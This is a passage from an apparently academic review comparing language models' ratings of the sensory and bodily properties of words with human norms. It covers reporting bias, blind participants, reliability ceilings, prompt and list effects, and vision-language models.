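Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, used a much larger set of 34,110 words and phrases from the Lancaster norms. Their model, SENSE, is a small neural network that predicts all eleven ratings from a word's embedding. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared error on words that SENSE had not seen. With BERT embeddings, the error was 0.016, about 43% lower than the 0.028 they got by giving every word the average rating. The typical error is √0.016, or 0.13, which is about 0.6 points on the original scale from 0 to 5.

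Taste and smell had the smallest errors of the six senses, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that text captures them well. Small errors alone don't establish this, because when most words score close to zero, a model that predicts low ratings will make small errors even if it ranks the words incorrectly.

### A test with invented words

Gupta and colleagues also tested SENSE on invented words such as "crilollering", which it gave the highest possible rating for hearing. BERT can process such a word by splitting it into familiar pieces. The researchers showed 281 students seven invented words at a time and asked which three were most related to a particular sense or body part. They then correlated the share of students who chose each word with SENSE's rating of it, using 28 words per dimension.

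| Dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Interoception | 0.73 |
| Hearing | 0.69 |
| Torso | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Hand/arm | 0.43 |
| Foot/leg | 0.25 |
| Smell | 0.18 |
| Touch | 0.16 |
| Head | 0.10 |
| Mouth/throat | −0.14 |

The correlations from interoception down to hand/arm are statistically significant, but all the values are uncertain because they are based on only 28 words. By the standard formula, the true correlation for smell could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the difference between smell and taste may be due to chance.

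The high score for interoception may also reflect grammar more than sensation. Students chose words containing "tion" 54% of the time for this sense, compared with 43% by chance, and one of SENSE's top choices was "caeduseousness". Many English abstract nouns end in "-tion" or "-ness", and these often name feelings, so the students and the model may have responded to the same endings.

### How word statistics produce circles and lines

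The colour wheel in GPT-4's similarity ratings raises the question of how a model could get such a regular shape from text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer for time and place. It starts from how often two words appear together compared with chance:

association = log( P(both words) / ( P(first word) × P(second word) ) ).

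The association is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Simple embedding models assign each word a list of numbers, so that multiplying the matching numbers for two words and adding the products gives approximately their association.

An invented example with the four seasons shows how a circle results. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. Four points on a plane reproduce these values exactly:

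- winter: (1, 0)
- spring: (0, 1)
- summer: (−1, 0)
- autumn: (0, −1)

The sum is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for winter and spring, and 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1 for winter and summer. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the model received only the associations.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the same happens for any evenly spaced items in a cycle if the association between two items depends only on how far apart they are, a property they call translation symmetry. Historical years have this property too, but they don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in larger language models.

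The researchers then erased all the associations between one month and another, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, and "beach", which appears more often with August. They could not recover the months from number words such as "one" and "two", which have little to do with the seasons.

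If the same holds for the senses, a model could learn how similar two experiences are even if nobody ever compared them in writing. Karkada and colleagues suggest that colours may work this way, but they tested only time and place. Colour words probably follow the rule less closely than months do. Writers often mention red with green or black with white, although the colours in each pair look very different. Words such as "sunset" and "flame" might compensate by linking red to orange. The theory concerns ordinary words, so it doesn't directly explain how a model gets a colour wheel from hex codes.

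### What people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what their readers already know, so unusual facts are overrepresented in text. This is called reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books.

To measure the bias, Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. They then counted how often a colour word came directly before each object's name in the books. People mentioned colours less often when they were easier to guess. A colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars.

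Early text-only models reproduced this bias, but later ones largely avoided it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to much larger models. The table shows how often each system named the right colour for the 198 objects with one typical colour.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common colour word before the object's name | 44% |
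| GPT-2 | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 43% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | 20% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82% |
| PaLM, largest version | 81% |

The GPT-3 and PaLM models first received five example questions with answers. Without these examples, the largest versions scored 71% and 53%, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the task. But the smallest GPT-3 did badly even with examples, which suggests that size also mattered.

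The larger models overcame the bias even though they too learned from text alone. Liu and colleagues point out that counts of neighbouring words miss much of what a text contains. A sentence such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" gives the typical colour but does not put "yellow" directly before "banana". A model that can use longer passages has access to this information.

Scale may help less with things that people rarely write down. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of about two billion captions describe where one visible thing is in relation to another. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog usually writes "a cat and a dog". Kamath and colleagues argue that collecting more captions doesn't solve this, because the new ones leave out the same things. They consider colour an easier case than "before", because black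 looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" describe very different scenes.

### What people born blind learn from language

People who have been blind from birth show how much a person can learn about appearance without seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. They compared how often blind and sighted participants put each pair of animals in the same group.

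| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour, even though colour was easier to describe. Sighted participants described their colour groups briefly and in much the same words, such as "white" or "black and white", while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. This suggests that blind people did not learn mainly by remembering descriptions, since they should then have done best on colour.

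Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said a hippo has fur, a reasonable guess about a land mammal. This kind of inference doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, sheep and swans are all white.

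Reporting bias could also explain the result for colour, because people may rarely mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text and concluded that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn those colours.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, proposed that blind people might learn about appearance from the patterns in which words occur. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that inference would help models learn from text too, for example by inferring that bears have fur from the fact that lions do. The two proposals are similar because, if "bear" and "lion" have similar embeddings, a model that has learned that lions have fur will tend to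 predict the same of bears, which is the same result as inferring it from the kind of animal a bear is.

### Comparing blind people with GPT models

Two studies gave blind people, sighted people and GPT models the same questions. In one, *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* (LNU, Pernell and colleagues, 2024), the questions were about how likely someone would be to see or hear something in different situations. It might be next to the person, across the street or a block away, and the person might glance or stare at it. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and these correlated highly with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's answers also depended on size, distance and time in much the way people's did. But both models underestimated how well people can see and hear.

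Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours objects are likely to have. Some objects, such as a fairy tale book, benefit from being colourful, while others, such as an instruction manual, don't. They compared each person's answers with the average answers of a separate group of 40 sighted people. The average correlation was 0.72 for sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual blind and sighted people at about 0.50.

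Like both blind and sighted participants, GPT-4 gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Blind participants often explained their answers by the object's purpose, saying, for example, that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from people who can see. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about an object's purpose or relies on the vast amount of text it has learned from.

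Both studies describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a vision-language model. The clearest evidence about text alone is therefore the high correlation between GPT-3.5's judgments and people's in the study of seeing and hearing.

Blind people can also judge how strongly others experience things by sight. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 people blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns on the six Lancaster senses. The blind group's average rating for sight (4.09) did not differ significantly from the sighted group's (4.36), but its average rating for touch was higher (3.35 compared with 2.74). Participants were rating how "people" experience things, yet their own experience seems to have affected their answers.

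Blindness may also make people rely more on language. *Embodied language of emotions* used word statistics from Italian to predict which parts of the body people connect with each emotion. The predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the answers of people born blind and 0.29 with those of sighted people.

Blind people are a very imperfect stand-in for text-only models, because they can feel that a ball is round, hear how far away a car is and ask questions when something puzzles them. Their knowledge of shape and distance shows that a person can learn about these without sight, but not that language alone is enough. Colour is the best case for comparison, since touch and hearing give no direct information about it.

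Language models also learn from more language than a person hears, so a fact that a person rarely hears may still appear many times in a model's training data. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly calls axolotls pink and aardvarks brown, while in earlier studies only about half of blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white.

### Why are ratings of movement weaker?

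Models match people less well on bodily action than on many other properties, and there are two main explanations. One is that people rarely describe their movements in detail. They write that someone threw a ball, but not how much the torso turned, because readers already know what throwing involves. The other is that knowledge of movement depends on bodily experience, so even detailed descriptions could not replace having thrown a ball.

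The existing results don't settle whether bodily experience is necessary or text just leaves out details. GPT-4 rated how easily people can grasp an object much as people do, so a model can learn at least some facts about action without a body. Chlapanis and colleagues found that larger models did not get better at rating movement. That fits both explanations, since a larger model usually learns from the same kind of writing. Gupta and colleagues found no clear link between how well SENSE did on a dimension and how scarce the relevant training text was, but with only eleven dimensions they could easily have missed one.

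A better test would be to train two otherwise identical text-only models, adding many detailed descriptions of movement, such as dance lessons and physiotherapy instructions, to the training text of one. Researchers would then compare the models' ratings of action words that do not appear in the added text. If the additions raised the model's agreement with human ratings to the level of agreement between people, the original problem was missing text. If agreement improved only a little and stayed well below that level, the lack of bodily experience would be a more likely explanation.

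The results of training a model on recordings of movement would be harder to interpret. If the model's ratings matched human ratings more closely, that might be because bodily data are essential, or only because the recordings contained facts that nobody had written down. To find out which, researchers would also need to test a model that received the same facts in words.

People with different bodily experience offer another test. If adults who have never been able to move their legs rated "kick" and "climb" as other people do, human-like ratings would not require moving one's own legs. But these adults would still have seen other people kick and climb, so the result would not show that language alone is enough.

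*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* suggests that experience affects how people represent objects. In the study, blind and sighted people expressed the meanings of words using only gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for objects used by hand. The two groups were therefore most alike where they had similar experience of movement. But gestures are movements, so this task may depend more on bodily experience than a written rating does.

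## How much of the gap comes from the method and from human disagreement?

The method accounts for much of the gap on some dimensions, especially vision. In one experiment, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of vision rose from 0.38 to 0.70 when researchers changed only the other words on the list. Disagreement among human raters accounts for very little of the gap, as long as enough people rated each word.

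### The other words on the list

The experiment is from *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (December 2025), by Christopher Kello, Polyphony Bruna and Kanly Thao. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Gemini model eight of the Lancaster lists for the senses and eight for the body, each with 48 test words. Each model rated every list ten times, with the words in a new order each time, and they averaged the ratings.

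As in other studies, the models matched people better on the senses than on the body parts on these original lists. Taste had the closest match, with smell just behind, and vision had the weakest.

The team then made new lists from the same words. They sorted the 384 words for the senses by people's vision ratings and divided them in order into eight lists, from lowest rated to highest. They replaced the usual calibration and control words with the ten words that people had rated highest for vision. They did the same for the 384 words for the body, using ratings of mouth action. The models saw only the words, not the ratings.

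| Model | Vision: original lists | Vision: sorted lists | Mouth: original lists | Mouth: sorted lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

All eight correlations rose. One likely reason is that the ten clear examples showed the models what a rating of 5 looks like.

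But the sorted lists also revealed part of the answer. If every test word on a list is hard to see, a model can rate them all low just because they differ from the ten examples. Its correlation across the eight lists would then rise even if it could not order the words within any of them. The sorted scores may overstate what the models can do, and the method can't be used for words that people have not yet rated, because sorting requires those ratings. A fairer test would keep the lists random and change only the examples.

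The lack of calibration words can't fully explain the low vision scores that Conde and colleagues found in 2025, when they asked GPT-4o about one word at a time. GPT-4o scored only 0.38 here even with the original calibration words, while GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the same lists.

Researchers disagree about whether to have models rate words in lists at all. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend a separate query for each word, because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. To check for this, they suggest having the model rate the list in two orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below about 0.96, the answers probably depend on each other.

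Kello and colleagues instead averaged over ten random lists, which lets the model compare words while evening out the influence of any one neighbouring word. They got higher correlations for GPT-4 on the Glasgow dimensions than Trott did with single-word queries, although the two studies used different words. Setting the temperature to zero changed the correlations by less than 0.01.

Examples can help with single-word queries too. For concreteness ratings, the guide by Conde and colleagues gives three words that should be rated 1 and three that should be rated 5. Without such examples, a model may rate every word between 2 and 4. If it also answers in whole numbers, hundreds of words will tie, hiding the differences between them.

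Only the human raters saw drawings of the body parts, which may also contribute to the gap, especially for vague labels such as "head excluding mouth". Researchers could test this by giving a vision-language model the same questions with and without the drawings.

### Could the models have memorized the ratings?

The Lancaster and Glasgow ratings are on the internet, so models may have been trained on them. Memorized ratings would raise a model's score and make the measured gap smaller than the true one, so they can't explain why models fall short of people.

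Kello and colleagues argue that models do not simply recall the published ratings. They give three reasons, based on an experiment in which the same four models rated 390 words on eleven properties, nine of them from the Glasgow norms.

The prompts invited decimals, like those in the published averages, but the models answered almost entirely in whole or half numbers, which rules out word-for-word copying of the published numbers. A model could still have learned from the tables that a particular word scores about 4. Kello and colleagues add that a model could not have averaged the individual Glasgow ratings, because Scott and colleagues published only averages and standard deviations. This argument doesn't apply to the Lancaster norms, because Lynott and colleagues put every participant's ratings online.

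The models also did worse on properties that people disagreed about, such as arousal, dominance and humour, whereas a model that copied average ratings should do equally well on all of them. This is fairly weak evidence against copying, because the correlation was modest (−0.32) and rests on eleven properties. A model that had memorised some ratings and estimated the rest could also show the same pattern.

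Words on which people's ratings varied more also tended to be those on which a model's ratings varied more from run to run, with correlations from about 0 to 0.5. Kello and colleagues know of no way for a memorized standard deviation to control how much separate answers vary. A simpler explanation is that a word with an average near either end of the scale leaves little room for variation, whether the ratings come from people or a model. The two spreads would then be related even if a model recalled each average and added random noise. Comparing only words with similar averages would remove this problem.

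The experiment with sorted lists is somewhat stronger evidence that the models weren't recalling Lancaster ratings. If they were, the original lists should have helped them at least as much as new ones, but the models scored higher with the new lists.

In a third experiment, the team asked the models how many milliseconds people take, on average, to start reading a word aloud. Psychologists have published such data for decades. The models' answers accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation between words, compared with 34% for a formula based on four simple properties of each word. The models gave far too much weight to a word's length and none to its first sound, which affects when a microphone picks up the voice. So models don't automatically reproduce published numbers, though they may still have memorized the ratings.

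The low scores are better evidence against memorization than any of these arguments, because a model that had memorized the Lancaster averages would score higher than 0.38 for vision. Where scores are high, the best check is to collect new ratings, which no model could have seen in training. Conde and colleagues recommend doing this for about 1,000 words. With a fully open model, researchers can also search the training text for the norms.

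### How high could a correlation be?

Chance error in the human averages limits how high a model can score. To calculate this limit, we can write the published average for a word as H = T + e, where T is the average that an unlimited number of similar people would give and e is the error from asking only about 18. Likewise, we can write the model's rating as M = U + f, where U is the part that stays the same across runs and f is the part that varies randomly.

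The errors e and f are unrelated to each other and to T and U. They make the ratings more spread out, but they don't make H and M rise and fall together. The covariance of H and M is therefore the same as that of T and U, and

observed correlation = covariance(T, U) / (SD(H) × SD(M)),

where SD is the standard deviation. The reliability of the human averages is the share of their variance that comes from T, which means that SD(H) = SD(T) / √(human reliability). The same holds for the model. Substituting both gives

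observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability).

If the model's ratings contain no random error and its true correlation with people is 1, the observed correlation equals the square root of the human reliability, called the reliability ceiling. Lynott and colleagues report the reliability of each dimension as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of raters and with how well they agree.

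| Dimension | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Smell | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Hearing | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Foot/leg | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Touch | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Interoception | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mouth/throat | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Hand/arm | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Vision | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Torso | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Head | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Human disagreement can't explain a correlation as low as 0.4 with these averages. Even for the head, correcting for error in the human ratings would raise it only to 0.43 (0.4/0.92). Disagreement also doesn't explain why GPT-4 matched people better on vision (0.76) than on foot action (0.58) in Xu and colleagues' study, because the foot ratings are slightly more reliable than the vision ratings.

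A model's own inconsistency can matter more. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rating. GPT-4's four runs agreed at only 0.36 on head action. If that figure describes single runs, the average of four has a reliability of 4 × 0.36 / (1 + 3 × 0.36), or 0.69. The ceiling for the head then drops from 0.92 to √(0.85 × 0.69), or 0.77. Averaging more runs would recover most of the loss.

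### How many people is a model worth?

For hand action, the average of 19 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.91, which by the same formula means that one person's ratings have a reliability of only about 0.35. Disagreement between people therefore has a large effect when researchers compare a model with individuals, as Xu and colleagues did in their second analysis, even though averaging removes most of it.

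One can then estimate how closely the average of a few new raters would match the published norms and compare that with the correlations Xu and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | One person | Two people | Three people | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Touch | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hand/arm | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
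| Foot/leg | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

By this estimate, GPT-4 was equivalent to three or four people on vision, two or three on touch, one or two on hand action, and slightly less than one on foot action. These numbers are rough because the reliabilities use the ratings themselves, while GPT-4's scores use ranks. But they agree with the direct comparison, in which GPT-4 did better than a single person on the first three dimensions and slightly worse on foot action.

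*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* finds this number more directly. The researchers collect new human ratings and count how many people's ratings they must average to equal GPT-4's correlation with the published norms. They call this count the "number needed to beat". Their four datasets cover concreteness, valence, how related two uses of a word are, and how much a word sounds like what it means, so none measures a particular sense.

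Disagreement matters more in norms with fewer raters. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, at least ten people rated each sentence. Agreement was low (0.64 for perception and 0.47 to 0.50 for action), but these figures describe individual raters. They imply a ceiling of about 0.95 for perception and 0.90 for action when ratings are averaged over ten people.

When Trott combined all the dimensions of each kind, GPT-4's ratings correlated with these averages at 0.84 for perception and 0.64 for action. Dividing by the ceilings raises the correlations to 0.89 and 0.71, so the difference shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.18. People's disagreement about action therefore explains less of GPT-4's weakness there than the individual figures suggest.

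This calculation depends on combining the dimensions, which raises the correlations for both people and GPT-4. Nearly everyone rates sight above smell for most words, so a model that does the same gets a higher correlation. GPT-4's combined score for perception, 0.84, is higher than its score on any single sense. The ceiling for one dimension, such as the head, could be well below 0.90.

The 2026 rating test by Chlapanis and colleagues gives two ceilings, 0.78 and 0.89, and the square root may also explain the difference. The appendix defines the ceiling as the correlation between two groups of raters of the same size. That correlation is the reliability, and a model without random error could reach its square root. The square root of 0.78 is 0.88, very close to the 0.89 in the main text. If this explanation is right, the best overall score, 0.76, leaves clear room for improvement, and the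 claim that the strongest models are essentially at the human ceiling is too strong.

### Scales on which most words score near zero

The taste and smell ratings are highly reliable mainly because everyone agrees on the large differences, such as "pizza" having a strong taste and "algebra" having none. The order of the many words rated near zero is much less certain, since a single rater's score can move a word past many others. Trott and Bergen note that for some words every Lancaster rater gave the same low rating, mostly for smell and taste, so people did not distinguish between these words at all.

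An example shows how far this can lower a Spearman correlation. Suppose that 5 words out of 100 smell strongly and the other 95 hardly smell. A model puts the 5 strong words at the top in the right order, but orders the rest in a way that has nothing to do with people's ratings. The squared differences in rank add up to 142,880, so the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 142,880 / (100 × 9,999) = 0.14.

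The model correctly identifies everything that smells, but its score is close to zero. If it also rated the 95 weak words near zero, its Pearson correlation would be close to 1.

The example is realistic, since smell is the strongest sense for only 216 of the 39,707 Lancaster entries and taste for only 890. Spearman correlation may therefore understate how well models do on these two senses. Kello and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings rather than their ranks, which probably helps explain why taste came out best in their study.

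Vision does not have this problem, so its low scores more likely come from the lack of a clear standard, as the sorted lists suggest.

### Rating a word and describing it freely

Models match people much less closely when asked to list whatever comes to mind for abstract nouns, as in the experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues. The researchers counted sensory and motor properties, feelings and inner states, social properties, and verbal associations, and checked whether models gave each kind of answer for the same words as people did.

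Averaged over the four categories, no model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, while the estimated ceiling was 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and a different set of categories, the best score was 0.36 and the ceiling was 0.91. In the first experiment, the three leading models examined closely gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people, but for different words. Models from different companies also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

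Skill at rating did not carry over to listing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score in the rating test, 0.76, but came twelfth of the 21 models in the first listing experiment, with 0.28. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.71 on ratings but came last in that experiment, with 0.20.

Several features of the method could have lowered the listing scores, but none seems large enough to account for the gap:

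- **Translation.** In the first experiment, people had responded to German words and the models to English translations. But the second experiment used other materials and gave nearly the same result.
- **Sorting the answers.** A Gemini model assigned the answers to categories and agreed with a human expert 67% of the time, compared with 77% for two human coders in the original study. When people sorted the answers of three leading models instead, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.
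- **Too few answers.** Each model completed the task ten times. Running Gemma 3 4B a hundred times raised its score from 0.31 to 0.32.
- **Choice of words.** The rating test included concrete nouns, which are easier. When models listed properties of concrete words, their correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, which is better but still far below the human ceiling.

Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the gap to training on next-word prediction, which rewards a model for learning which words go together. Chat training may also contribute, because it teaches a model to give informative answers. A chatbot may respond to "art" with something like a definition, while a person thinks of a favourite painting. Comparing models before and after chat training would help separate the two causes.

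A model can also contain information that appears in neither its ratings nor its lists. Chlapanis and colleagues examined Gemma 3 4B and 12B with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal numbers into separate features, each active for a limited range of text. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The features also covered the senses, although Gemma 3 4B's own sensory ratings correlated with people's at about −0.09. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat, but with 751 words, the best of 10,000 random features would reach only about 0.15.

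### Telling a model to see or hear

The wording of a prompt can also change how a model represents text. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions of images and sounds to Qwen3 models trained only on text. Some prompts told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some told it to imagine hearing it, and some did neither. Each model then wrote a continuation of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers averaged its internal activations over those tokens.

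They compared the result with a model trained only on images, which received the pictures, and another trained only on sounds, which received the recordings. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. They then found the ten pictures or sounds that the other model represented most similarly to the caption's own picture or sound, and counted how many items appeared in both sets of ten. If three did, the score for that caption is 0.3.

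In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the cue to see moved representations closer to the image model's and further from the sound model's. The cue to hear had the opposite effect. With no cue, the captions closest to one about a Thai fried rice dish included descriptions of a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea, apparently because the model wrote about geography. With the cue to see, it wrote about omelette and shrimp, and the closest captions described other food.

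The cues improved the match only when the model wrote a continuation. They made it worse when the researchers used the model's representation of the prompt alone. Removing the sensory words from a continuation weakened the match, and so did adding ten random visual words to a caption, so the model had to produce details that suited the scene.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a possible weakness in the usual method, which is that rating prompts typically ask for only a number. Trott, for example, limited GPT-4 to ten tokens per answer. A model might give better ratings if it first described how a thing looks or sounds. But Wang and colleagues compared the language model with other computer models, so their results don't show that this would make its ratings more human.

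The benefit was sometimes small, though. When Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions about images from captions alone, prompting it to "see" raised its accuracy only from 64.8% to 67.1%. Longer reasoning also barely improved performance on smell in Makri and colleagues' tests.

### What a correlation shows about a model

A low correlation is weak evidence that a model lacks information. GPT-4o's score for vision nearly doubled without any change to the model, and Gemma 3 4B contained features that matched people's sensory ratings even though its answers did not. To show that a model has not learned something, researchers would need to find the same failure with several prompts, word lists and tasks.

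A high correlation shows that a model ranks words in roughly the same order as people do, but a model can achieve one with few distinctions between words. Suppose a model gives a 4 to the half of the words that people rate as more visible and a 2 to the rest. Its Spearman correlation with people would be 0.87, which is higher than GPT-4's 0.76 for vision. Yet it would give the same rating to "rainbow", one of the most visible words in the norms, and to a word just above the middle.

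The remaining errors may also fall mainly on certain kinds of words. When Trott asked GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of words are, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 in one dataset and 0.81 in another. But GPT-4 rated opposites as far more similar than people did, and its errors were larger for concrete words than for abstract ones. A psychologist who used such ratings to compare concrete and abstract words could therefore mistake the model's errors for a difference in how people judge them.

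A high correlation does not show how a model arrived at its ratings. A person may rate "perfume" by remembering a smell, while a text-only model relies on patterns in what people have written. The correlation depends only on the ratings, so a high one is not evidence that the model experiences smell.

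## Does training on images close the gap?

No study has shown that training on images closes the gap. In the best comparisons, it produced small gains or none. Models may have little left to gain on sensory judgments, since the text-only Qwen3 8B came close to the best vision-language models in Chlapanis and colleagues' 2026 rating test.

### Comparing one product with another

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people much better than GPT-3.5 did, and they looked for signs that training on images was the reason. If it was, the gains should be largest on the dimensions most closely related to vision. They measured this relation by correlating people's ratings on each dimension with their ratings for vision, ignoring the sign. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.02 for the torso and 0.01 for taste.

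They measured the gains with the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where improvement is harder. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 0.44 in z, while an equal rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is a gain of 0.32.

How strongly each of the 18 dimensions is related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 (R² = 0.70) and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. Touch ratings also improved. Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images may carry over to touch, since people learn the shapes of objects through both senses.

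GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, including its training text and probably its size. Xu and colleagues call their analysis a pilot and acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to isolate the effect of images.

The individual gains also fit the explanation less well than the R² suggests. By the published correlations, GPT-4 gained 1.26 on imageability but only 0.72 on vision. GPT-3.5 scored 0.26 on imageability, which is oddly low given its 0.71 on concreteness. People rate these two properties very similarly, so GPT-3.5 could have done much better on imageability by repeating its concreteness ratings. It probably handled the imageability question badly, and a model that handles questions better would improve there whether or not it was trained on images.

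Similarity tests by Marjieh and colleagues suggest that training on images does not explain GPT-4's improvement. If it did, GPT-4 should have improved most on colour. They found that its correlations were higher than the average of the other two GPT models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. On the Fisher scale, the gain is clearly larger for pitch (about 0.59) than for colour (about 0.37), even though pictures don't show what a tone sounds like. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

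DeepSeek-V3 is another problem for the visual explanation. Xu and colleagues found this text-only model comparable to GPT-4, so a model can reach GPT-4's level without images, whatever produced GPT-4's own gains. However, DeepSeek-V3's training text probably included some writing by vision-language models, which could pass on a little of what those models had learned from pictures.

Newer models that take more kinds of input don't always do better. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, on 3,611 Lancaster words. The last column shows how closely the average ratings of two groups of ten people agreed.

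| Sense | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o did worse on vision and no better on hearing. Its only clear gain was on interoception, which cameras and microphones don't record.

The low score doesn't show that the extra training did harm. Kello and colleagues raised GPT-4o's vision score by 0.32 by changing the word list, so the low score here may come from the way GPT-4o uses the rating scale. GPT-4o also gave higher touch ratings than people did, averaging 2.26 compared with 1.21. If changing the word list can shift a score by 0.32, a difference of 0.25 between two products can hardly measure the effect of images.

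### Text-only models and their vision-language versions

A better comparison is to give the same written questions to a vision-language model and to the text-only model it was built from. Most vision-language models have three parts, according to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). A visual encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. The comparison is possible because the language model is often a finished text-only model that the developers have trained further.

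*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such pairs. The first test, SensoryVec, uses 349 groups of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes an item if its embedding of "small" is closer to that of "little" than to that of "big", so guessing would give 50%. For most models, the researchers placed each word in three sentences and averaged the embeddings from the model's last layer.

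| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.2% | VisualBERT | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.1% | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 66.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.3% | Qwen2-VL 7B | 63.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 61.3% | Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.6% | LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 58.5% |

Four of the five pairs differ by less than a point, and VisualBERT did much worse than BERT.

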